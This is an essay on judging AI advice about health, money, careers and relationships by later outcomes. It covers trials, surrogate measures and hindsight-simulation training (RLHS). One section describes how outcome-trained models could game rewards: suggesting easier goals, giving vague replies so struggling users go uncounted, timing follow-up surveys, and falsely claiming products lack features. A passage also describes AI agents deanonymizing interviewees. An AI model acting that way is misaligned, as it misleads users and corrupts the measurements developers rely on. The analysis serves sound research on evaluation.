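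The choice of target can matter as much as the accuracy of the measurement. *Type 2 Diabetes Pharmacotherapy De-Escalation Through AI-Enabled Lifestyle Modifications* reports a trial with 150 adults in which the target was an HbA1c below 6.5% without any drug to lower blood sugar except metformin. After a year, 71.0% of people in an AI-supported programme had met it, compared with 2.4% of those in usual care. A patient who kept their blood sugar at a healthy level with insulin counted as a failure. That was reasonable in a trial about reducing medication, but the same target would be a poor test of advice to a patient who is happy with their insulin.

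In all these trials, participants already had a goal that doctors considered sensible, but many people who ask a chatbot about their health are still deciding what they want. An 80-year-old with cancer may prefer six good months at home to a year of hospital treatment. Advice that helped her get that would count as a failure if it were judged by how long she lived. Weight loss is also an ambiguous measure, because someone with an eating disorder may lose 5% of their weight by following terrible advice.

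### Answers set in advance

Researchers can avoid waiting for results by agreeing on the right answer beforehand. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 people in the UK on ten invented medical cases, such as a 20-year-old student who develops a sudden, severe headache. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each case, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

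When the models received the full case directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing the best action, and worse at naming conditions.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66–73% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants also often left the model's correct suggestion out of their final answer. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

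Neither scores on medical exam questions nor tests in which an AI model played the patient predicted these failures. The simulated patients got better results than real people did. The three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking about symptoms the user left out, but a developer can find that out only by testing them with real users.

Bean and colleagues measured the quality of decisions by doctors' judgment rather than by outcomes, so luck in how an illness turned out couldn't affect the score. But the participants weren't ill and didn't have to live with their choices. The method also requires a question on which experts agree. The three doctors could agree on when to call an ambulance, but career advisers might never agree on whether a particular person should become a teacher.

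Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* describes a study in which 1,000 adults wrote their own requests for advice on spending and investing. Economists put these requests to AI models and simulated the finances of people who followed the advice from age 22 to 89. The advice generally led the simulated people to save more and spread their investments, but it told those who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply even when they had savings. Simulation lets researchers estimate outcomes over 67 years without waiting for them, but the results depend on assumptions about wages, markets and taxes, and on the assumption that people follow the advice.

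### Careers and businesses

Earnings are easier to record than most results of personal advice. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan business owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. The businesses included fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet shops. Owners with the adviser could ask it anything, and it had instructions to answer with three to five practical suggestions. The researchers surveyed the owners four times over the next two months and combined their revenue and profit into one measure of performance.

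| Owners | Effect of the AI adviser, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 |
| Below-median performance before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Above-median performance before the trial | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 |

The adviser had no clear effect on average, but it seems to have harmed the weaker businesses and may have helped the stronger ones. The loss for the weaker group was nearly 10% of profit or revenue, and the gain for the stronger group was about 15%. The evidence that the effect differed between the groups is stronger than the evidence that the stronger group gained.

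In the 2024 version of the paper, the researchers thought the weaker owners did worse because they had asked for help with harder problems. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version, instead attributes the difference to which suggestions owners chose to carry out, and reports that neither the questions nor the advice seemed to account for it. Suppose a model suggests lower prices, longer opening hours and a new supplier, and one owner lowers prices while another changes supplier. Profit figures can show that the first owner lost money, but a developer also needs to know what each owner did to work out which suggestion was bad.

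The owners reported their own figures, so the results depended on their honesty and bookkeeping. Otis and colleagues gave the comparison group a business guide partly so that both groups would feel similar pressure to report progress. Two months is also a short time to judge business advice, because an owner who buys a second oven on good advice may show a loss at first.

Larger studies can use official records. *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?* (Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Bob Emploi, an automated French service that gave unemployed people personal advice on finding work. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen 56.3% of the 212,277 people in the experiment to use it, which raised use by 27 percentage points. Users felt more supported in their search, but the service did not improve any employment outcome over the next 18 months. The sample was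 large enough to make this result precise. A developer who had asked only whether users felt supported would have thought the service was working. Bob Emploi is older than ChatGPT, and a modern chatbot may give better advice.

*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) describes a trial in which 517 people used an AI career coach based on Claude, filled in a written questionnaire on similar topics, or received no support. After two weeks, the coached group had made more progress on their goals than the group without support, by 0.33 standard deviations, but not significantly more than the questionnaire group. Like commitment in the earlier career-planning trial, progress is a good sign only if the goal suits the person.

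*AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (Baier, 2026) describes an ongoing trial that randomly assigns about 4,000 young jobseekers to guidance from a person, an AI tool, both or neither. Before the guidance, participants say how much they value different features of a job. Six to nine months later, Baier will record their employment and earnings and score each person's job against those stated preferences. A low-paid job near home can then count as a success for someone who said location mattered most. Like other goals set beforehand, these preferences may change once people start work.

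### Relationships

Relationship advice has no objective measure of success like HbA1c, the blood test that shows how well diabetes is controlled. A developer could find out whether a couple still live together, but a break-up doesn't necessarily mean the advice was bad. Among the undecided people in Levitt's coin-toss study, those who broke up seem to have been happier six months later.

Suppose 100 people ask whether to leave their partners, and 40 of them would be better off if they left. One model advises everyone to stay. Another advises 30 of the 40 to leave, but also 5 of the other 60. If everyone follows the advice, the first model keeps all 100 couples together but is right for only 60 people. The second keeps 65 couples together and is right for 85 people (30 who leave and 55 who stay). Counting break-ups as successes would be no better, because a model that told everyone to leave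 would get a perfect score while being right for only 40.

Records of harm can also mislead. Calls to the police may increase after good advice because a woman who used to hide her partner's violence has started to report it. A year without calls may mean that she is safe or that she is too frightened to call.

Contact between relatives is easier to interpret after a quarrel that both sides want to end. If two sisters who had not spoken for a year now have lunch every month, the letter a model helped one of them write probably did no harm. But a user may have good reason to avoid a parent who keeps borrowing money, and a count of phone calls would make that choice look like a bad result.

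Results for the other people involved matter too. Suppose a model advises a man to fight for a larger share of the house in a divorce. He gains £20,000 and pays £8,000 in legal fees, so his bank records show a gain of £12,000. His wife loses £20,000 and also pays £8,000 in fees. A developer who could see only the man's accounts would reward this advice, even though the couple are £16,000 worse off between them and their children may have spent a year listening to them argue.

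An evaluation can include the partner's results without giving all their wishes equal weight. A violent husband may be miserable after his wife leaves, but that is no reason to advise her to stay. Where neither person has done anything wrong, though, advice that makes the user slightly happier but seriously harms the partner is hard to call good.

### Surrogate measures

The most important results often take years to appear, so researchers use surrogate measures, which are early measurements that stand in for a later outcome. Doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes, and a career adviser might use employment after three months as a surrogate for a stable career. A surrogate can predict the outcome well among people in general and still mislead researchers about the effect of a particular kind of advice.

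Suppose 100 jobseekers get ordinary advice and 100 similar jobseekers are told to take the first job they are offered. The outcome that matters is whether the people in each group are working three years later.

| Situation after three months | Ordinary advice | "Take the first offer" | Chance of working after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a job that suits them | 45 people | 30 people | 90% |
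| In a job that does not suit them | 15 people | 50 people | 50% |
| Still looking | 40 people | 20 people | 60% |

With the second kind of advice, 80 people are working after three months, compared with 60 with the first. But after three years, only 64 are working (27 + 25 + 12), compared with 72 with the first (40.5 + 7.5 + 24). The surrogate has improved while the outcome has got worse, even though nobody tried to manipulate the measure.

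A developer who had data only on ordinary advice would have overestimated how many people in the second group were working after three years. Among people given ordinary advice, 80% of those with a job after three months were working three years later, compared with 60% of those still looking. In the second group, 80 people had a job after three months and 20 were still looking, so these rates give a forecast of 0.8 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 76 people in work, which is 12 too many.

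The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for surrogates in 1989. A surrogate is valid for a treatment if testing whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. In practice, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also capture the treatment's whole effect. Once we know someone's surrogate result, learning which treatment they received should not change our forecast:

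P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Employment after three months fails this condition. Among people employed by then, 80% of those given ordinary advice were still working after three years, compared with 65% of those told to take the first offer. The advice affected later employment by changing which jobs people took, and the three-month measure did not record this.

A surrogate that works for one kind of advice may fail for another. If the model starts recommending something new, the relationship between early and late results may change. To check, the developer would need the long-term results that the surrogate was supposed to replace.

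*Does Job Search Assistance Really Raise Employment?*, by Cottier, Flueckiger and colleagues, reports a pattern much like the one in the example. The randomised pilot study used official records to follow jobseekers. Those assigned to job search help were more likely to be working in the first year. This advantage disappeared in the second year and became a disadvantage in the third, because they found jobs faster but also lost them faster. With only the first 12 months of records, the programme would have looked like a success.

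One remedy is to combine several early measures. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang call the result a surrogate index, and it takes three steps:

1. Find a data set that follows people for long enough to include both the early measures and the final outcome, and use it to learn how the first predict the second.
2. Record the same early measures for everyone in a new trial, and use them to predict each person's final outcome.
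3. Compare the average predictions for the groups in the trial. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

In the example, an index that recorded both whether people had a job and whether it suited them would correctly predict 72 and 64 people in work. The method requires a fair comparison between the groups. It also requires that the early measures together capture every way the advice affects the outcome, and that they predict the outcome equally well in the old data and the new trial. A recession could violate the last requirement, for example if employers dismissed recent recruits who would have kept their jobs a few years earlier.

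Baier plans to use a surrogate index to project the Kenyan jobseekers' earnings, job quality and longest spell of employment four years ahead, based on a long-running survey of other Kenyans. Baier will also check for signs that the guidance has merely persuaded people. If so, Baier expects participants to follow the advice and search harder at first, but then to regret their choices more and leave their jobs sooner. The first two changes would look like success in the surveys taken after four to six weeks. The trial is due to end in July 2027.

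## Training on later results, real or simulated

A developer can use a trial to find out which of two models gives better advice. Training needs much more information because it involves scoring thousands of individual replies, and most of the results that matter would arrive long after training had finished. A developer could wait for those results, or could have an AI model simulate what happens to the user and then ask for a rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a simulation method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation.

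### How hindsight simulation works

The method adds a simulated result between the advice and the rating:

1. A user, real or simulated, talks to the chatbot.
2. The user makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts how events unfold, simulates the result. For example, the buyer may find that the television lacks a feature they needed.
4. An evaluator looks at two such conversations with their results and picks the better one.
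5. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices, as in ordinary RLHF.

Without step 3, the evaluator has to guess how the decision will turn out, and the chatbot's reply can influence that guess.

To make this precise, Liang and colleagues define the user's utility as the total value of everything that follows the conversation:

*U* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … + γᴺ*r*ₙ, with *n* = *N*

Here *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on measure how good each later period is by the user's preferences. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes more distant periods count less, and *N* is the number of periods after the first.

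Nobody knows *U* when the conversation ends, so a rating given then can reflect only an expectation. The foresight value is the utility the user expects, given what they believe after reading the reply. The hindsight value is the expected utility according to the world model. Both depend on what the user will probably do. The chatbot can change the user's beliefs, but it can't influence how the world model estimates utility if the developer keeps the conversation out of that model's prompt.

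In the bakery example, suppose an honest reply gives the correct odds, and the user starts part-time. If the reply instead claims that leaving now has a 60% chance of success, when the true chance is 30%, the user resigns.

| Reply | User's choice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Start part-time | 16.25 | 16.25 |
| Over-optimistic | Leave now | 0.60 × 100 − 0.40 × 30 = 48 | 0.30 × 100 − 0.70 × 30 = 9 |

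Training on foresight value would strongly favour the false claim, whereas training on hindsight value would favour the honest reply, because the world model uses the same odds whatever the reply claims.

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, since its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot wrote. Their argument holds for exaggeration for its own sake, but the world model's mistakes can still lead to bad advice. If its estimate of the chance of success after resigning were 40%, its estimated value for leaving now would be 22, and training would favour any reply that got people to resign. Any estimate above about 36% would have this effect. The over-optimistic reply would then score well again, because hindsight value depends on what users do and not on whether the chatbot told them the truth.

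### Tests on shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about products, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the user chose one of three options or none. The chatbot could see a table of each option's price and eight features, although the table sometimes left a feature unspecified. The user couldn't see the features and had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television.

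The chatbots were two small models from Meta, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. A larger one, Llama 3.1 70B, played the user, the evaluator and the world model. For each subject, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the chatbots on 1,200 further cases.

They scored the user's choice as follows:

- 0 if the user took nothing,
- −1 if the chosen option did not meet the requirement, and
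- the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid if it did.

A customer who pays $1,860 for a suitable television when another costs $1,438 therefore scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77.

This table shows the results for Llama 2 on shopping advice, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 0.97 | −0.71 |
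| After a result simulated by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a result simulated by Llama 2 itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback were very satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. In one conversation, a similarly trained chatbot said the cheapest television had 8K resolution, although the table didn't give its resolution, and the customer bought it. The version trained with hindsight recommended the cheaper of the two televisions that did have 8K.

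Training on shopping also affected performance on other tasks. Llama 3's average score on a set of tests for false statements rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training with hindsight and fell to 0.43 after training on immediate feedback. Sycophancy, measured by how far the model's answers shifted with the user's preferences, changed less, falling from 0.685 to 0.667 with hindsight and rising to 0.700 with immediate feedback.

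### The study with real people

The researchers then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to a version of Llama 3 trained by ordinary RLHF or by RLHS. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

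| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer looking only at the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. For RLHF, those ratings did not correlate significantly with utility. The RLHS chatbot gave much better advice with no noticeable loss of approval, so frank advice doesn't have to be unpopular.

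Most people finished the study in about five minutes. They spent none of their own money, and the researchers decided what each participant needed. But participants learned their results from the product table rather than a simulation, so this is a fair test of whether simulated hindsight can produce better shopping advice.

In another study, Liang and colleagues checked whether Llama 3.1 70B behaved like real customers. The model made the same decisions as people 95% of the time and preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten scenarios. Ten matches are encouraging, but they would not be surprising even if the model agreed with the majority in only about 75% of such scenarios.

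### From televisions to life decisions

The method suited shopping because the world model could simulate a purchase by looking up the right answer in a table, such as whether the television had 8K. No table lists how a bakery will do or how a partner will react to news, so the world model would have to predict these outcomes, much as the adviser does.

The adviser's forecast and the simulator's would probably share mistakes, since language models learn from much of the same text. If that text includes too little about failed bakeries, the adviser will give optimistic odds and the simulated bakery will prosper. Evaluators would then reward the advice as if a real bakery had succeeded. Llama 2's success at simulating its own customers' results is weak evidence that this simulation would be accurate, because checking a product table is much easier than forecasting a business.

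The world model must also predict what the user will do. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) points out that a description of a user can look reasonable and still lack information needed to reproduce their behaviour. Its method finds such gaps by simulating a conversation and comparing it with the real one. A developer can't check a simulation of a user's divorce this way until the user has gone through the divorce.

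It is also hard to keep the adviser from influencing the world model. In a shop, the developer can leave out the conversation because the product table contains everything the world model needs. To simulate a resignation, the world model needs information about the user's savings, health and family, and much of this may come up only in reply to the adviser's questions. If the adviser has persuaded a man that his manager is bullying him, his later messages will describe the manager as a bully. A world model given those messages will predict that he is better off resigning, but excluding them may also exclude the fact that he has three children. The developer could use only the user's first message, which loses detail, or have a neutral interviewer collect the facts, which takes more of the user's time.

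People who move abroad or have children may come to want different things, unlike a simulated customer who needs an 8K television both before and after buying one. The developer therefore has to decide whether the simulated rating should reflect what the person wanted when they asked for advice or what they would want later. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that users can value the same result differently, and suggest building personal preferences and attitudes to risk into the simulation.

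Time is another difference. Liang and colleagues prove that judgements in hindsight get closer to the truth as the evaluator sees more of what follows. After *n* periods, at most γⁿ of the possible difference in utility is still unseen, where γ is the weight of each period relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and each period is a year, up to 90% is unseen after one year and up to 35% after ten. A long simulation can cover those years, but each step depends on earlier guesses. The researchers say decisions with several stages will need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

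Simulation should work best where known rules largely determine the results. A model could reliably calculate how many months of rent a redundancy payment would cover, or the total cost of a loan. These calculations could improve the financial part of advice about resigning, but they would help little in predicting whether the user would enjoy running a bakery.

### Waiting for real results

An early version of *RLHS* considered the simpler remedy of delaying human feedback. If users rated advice a year later, a developer could learn from real outcomes without relying on a simulator.

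By the time results arrive, the developer may have replaced the model that gave the advice. The developer could still train a preference model on the old messages, replies and results, and use it to score the new model's replies. But like any surrogate measure, the preference model could fail when the advice changes, because it would have no data on kinds of advice the old model never gave.

The data would also be sparse. Anthropic's April 2026 study included about 9,800 requests for career advice. If 10% of those users answered a survey a year later, the developer would have about 980 results covering resignations, pay negotiations, retraining and all other career decisions. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons for shopping alone. A large developer could survey far more people, but all of them would have to reveal what happened in their lives.

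To train on real results, a developer must link a reply to a later event, which might be an illness, an affair or a bankruptcy. Removing names offers limited protection. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) shows that widely available AI agents can search the web and suggest who took part in interviews that Anthropic had published. The method takes only a few ordinary instructions, and the requests look harmless when split into small tasks. A developer can keep its follow-up data unpublished, but a leak could be dangerous. For example, a violent husband might recognise his wife's account of leaving him even if no stranger could identify her.

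To compare advice fairly, a developer would want to vary it at random, and users would have to consent. People do agree to randomised studies of AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for longer became less lonely than the others, and the difference was still there two weeks after they returned to AI.

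Meaningful consent is harder to get for randomised advice than for a study that asks participants to stop using AI for two weeks. If a woman knows that chance will decide whether a model encourages her to leave her husband, she has good reason to ignore the answer, but if the developer doesn't tell her, she hasn't meaningfully agreed. One compromise is to ask users for general permission in advance and randomise only between replies when the developer has no reason to think one is better than another. This would rule out many experiments but allow those where the developer has most to learn.

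Even complete follow-up of individual replies would miss some effects. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 84.4% of participants said they used AI most often for productivity. Participants who gave up AI turned to other people for help with some tasks and spent more time socialising. One reply about a spreadsheet doesn't make someone lonely, so a reward based on individual replies would probably miss this effect.

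Li and colleagues describe a similar risk for advice. A user repeatedly asks whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, but together they make other explanations harder to consider. The researchers recommend evaluating the whole series of conversations. A developer that did this would get only one result for perhaps hundreds of replies and would have to work out which replies mattered.

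### How a model could earn rewards without giving good advice

Training makes replies that tend to come before high scores more common, whether or not they helped anyone. This can happen without anyone intending it or the model planning to cheat.

In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines had them, one for $950 and one for $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only the $950 machine did. The customer bought it and later learned that its racks were adjustable. That gave the customer no reason to complain, even though the customer had overpaid by $180.

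Training didn't penalize the mistake because the customer learned only about the product they chose. For a shop, the developer can fix this by showing the evaluator the full table of products. Real-life choices such as resigning have no such table, so rewarding the model when someone succeeds after resigning gives it no reason to have mentioned the weekend market stall.

Outcome rewards can also favour safe options, even when everyone reports their results honestly. RLHF usually trains models on comparisons between replies, so a developer might pair people at random and count the advice given to whoever ended up better off as the better reply.

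| Comparison | Who is better off more often | Who is better off on average |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the job or start part-time | Those who stay (75% of pairs) | Those who start part-time (16.25 against 0) |
| Stay in the job or leave now | Those who stay (70%) | Those who leave (9 against 0) |
| Start part-time or leave now | Those who start part-time (70%) | Those who start part-time (16.25 against 9) |

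A preference model trained on these pairs would give the highest score to staying in the job, which has the lowest average value. The shopping experiments largely avoided this problem because a television either had 8K or didn't. For riskier choices, the developer should train on the average value of the results instead.

If the reward depends on whether users reach their goals, a model can get a higher reward by suggesting easier goals. A user who plans to sell bread at two summer fairs will almost certainly succeed, while one who starts a part-time bakery has a 25% chance of success. Suggesting the fairs would get a higher score even if they were worth very little to the user.

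A model trained on later results can raise its measured success rate by affecting which users are counted. Suppose 50 users are in a strong position and 80% of them will do well with advice. Another 50 are in trouble, and good advice would raise their chance of doing well from 30% to 40%. If the model advises everyone, 40 + 20 = 60 of the 100 do well. If it gives the second group replies so vague that the developer doesn't count them as advice, the measured success rate rises from 60% to 80%, but five fewer people do well. To prevent this, the developer must follow up with everyone who asked for advice and compare their results with what was likely for similar users.

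Besides explaining away bad results, a model can influence users' reports by choosing when to ask for them. It may learn to ask during the first happy weeks after a user quits a job. The developer can prevent this by fixing the dates in advance.

It might be safer to use outcome data only to test finished models. Models would then not be trained to exploit the measure's flaws. But a developer who tried 50 versions and released the one with the best results would still be selecting for those flaws to some extent.

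A developer could also reward accurate forecasts instead of good results. If the model gives a probability *p* that the part-time bakery will succeed, the developer can later apply a penalty of (*p* − 1)² if it succeeds and *p*² if it fails. The expected penalty is lowest when *p* equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 25%, an honest forecast of 25% has an expected penalty of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19, while a flattering forecast of 60% has an expected penalty of 0.31.

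This reward works even if people disagree about whether the user should want a bakery. It discourages flattery about the odds, but it could still favour predictable plans, since an honest forecast of 95% has an expected penalty of only about 0.05. To avoid that, the developer would need to compare forecasts for the same plan and leave the recommendation out of the score. Even a model that forecasts the odds accurately may give bad advice because it overlooks what the user cares about.

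### Comparison with written principles

To reduce sycophancy, Anthropic has a copy of Claude grade replies against written principles. This avoids waiting for outcomes, because the grader can score every reply within seconds. The conversations can be fictional, so users don't have to report what happened later, such as a divorce.

Principles can also protect things that results don't show. Anthropic says its principles call for guidance that is honest and preserves the user's autonomy, and it has begun to report how well Claude follows them in its system cards, which it publishes for new models. If a model uses an invented statistic to frighten a woman into a medical test, and the test finds a treatable cancer, the reply would earn a high reward in training based on outcomes. A grader checking for honesty should not reward the reply, provided it recognises that the statistic is false.

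In the dishwasher conversation, a grader that could see the product table would have caught the false statement before the purchase, but the RLHS experiments did not include such a grader. The AI evaluator that gave immediate feedback played a customer who could not see the hidden features, and judged which shop's service was more satisfactory. The results therefore show that hindsight improves on the judgement of a poorly informed customer, but they do not show that it improves on grading for honesty.

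For life advice, the grader has no table either and must rely on its own assumptions about what usually happens. If it assumed that people torn about resigning generally do better to stay, it would mark down replies that encouraged them to leave, and repeated grading would reinforce the assumption. Levitt's coin-toss study suggests that this assumption may be wrong, but nobody could have learned that from reading conversations. A written principle against overstating the odds doesn't give a model the odds themselves.

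### Anthropic's follow-up research

Anthropic's April 2026 study did not establish whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or who people would have asked instead. Some users had alternatives, since 22% mentioned seeking support from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The company proposed follow-up interviews and suggested conducting them with Anthropic Interviewer, its AI tool for research interviews.

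Anthropic has since shown that it can return to users months later. It surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, asking about life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships, and matched their answers to usage data (Faisal, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, 2026). Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their well-being than how much they used Claude.

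*有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that only users' sense of capability got significantly worse, falling from an average of 4.21 to 4.12. Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27. Everyone in the study used Claude, so the study can't show whether they would have felt less capable without it. The questions were also about life in general, so Anthropic can't learn from the answers whether someone who asked about resigning was right to resign.

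Anthropic's privacy terms allow some of the necessary comparisons. For interviews since 23 March 2026, the company may analyse one person's answers across several studies, combine them with aggregated summaries of how that person uses Claude, and use them for "research and improvements". For interviews in December 2025, it said it would use the answers to improve its models and keep them for up to five years.

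Aggregated summaries protect users' privacy better than full transcripts, but they are less useful for training. They might show that people who often ask about relationships become less satisfied with their own, but not which reply came before a breakup that the user regretted. Rewarding individual replies would require linking each reply to what happened afterward.

Follow-up research can still influence a model without being used as a reward. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, the team behind this research turns its findings into changes in Claude's behaviour and new evaluations. If many people said in interviews that they regretted sending messages Claude had written for them, the company could add a principle that Claude should first ask what the user wants to say. A grader could apply that principle to every new reply, and the company could check in later interviews whether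 fewer people had regrets.
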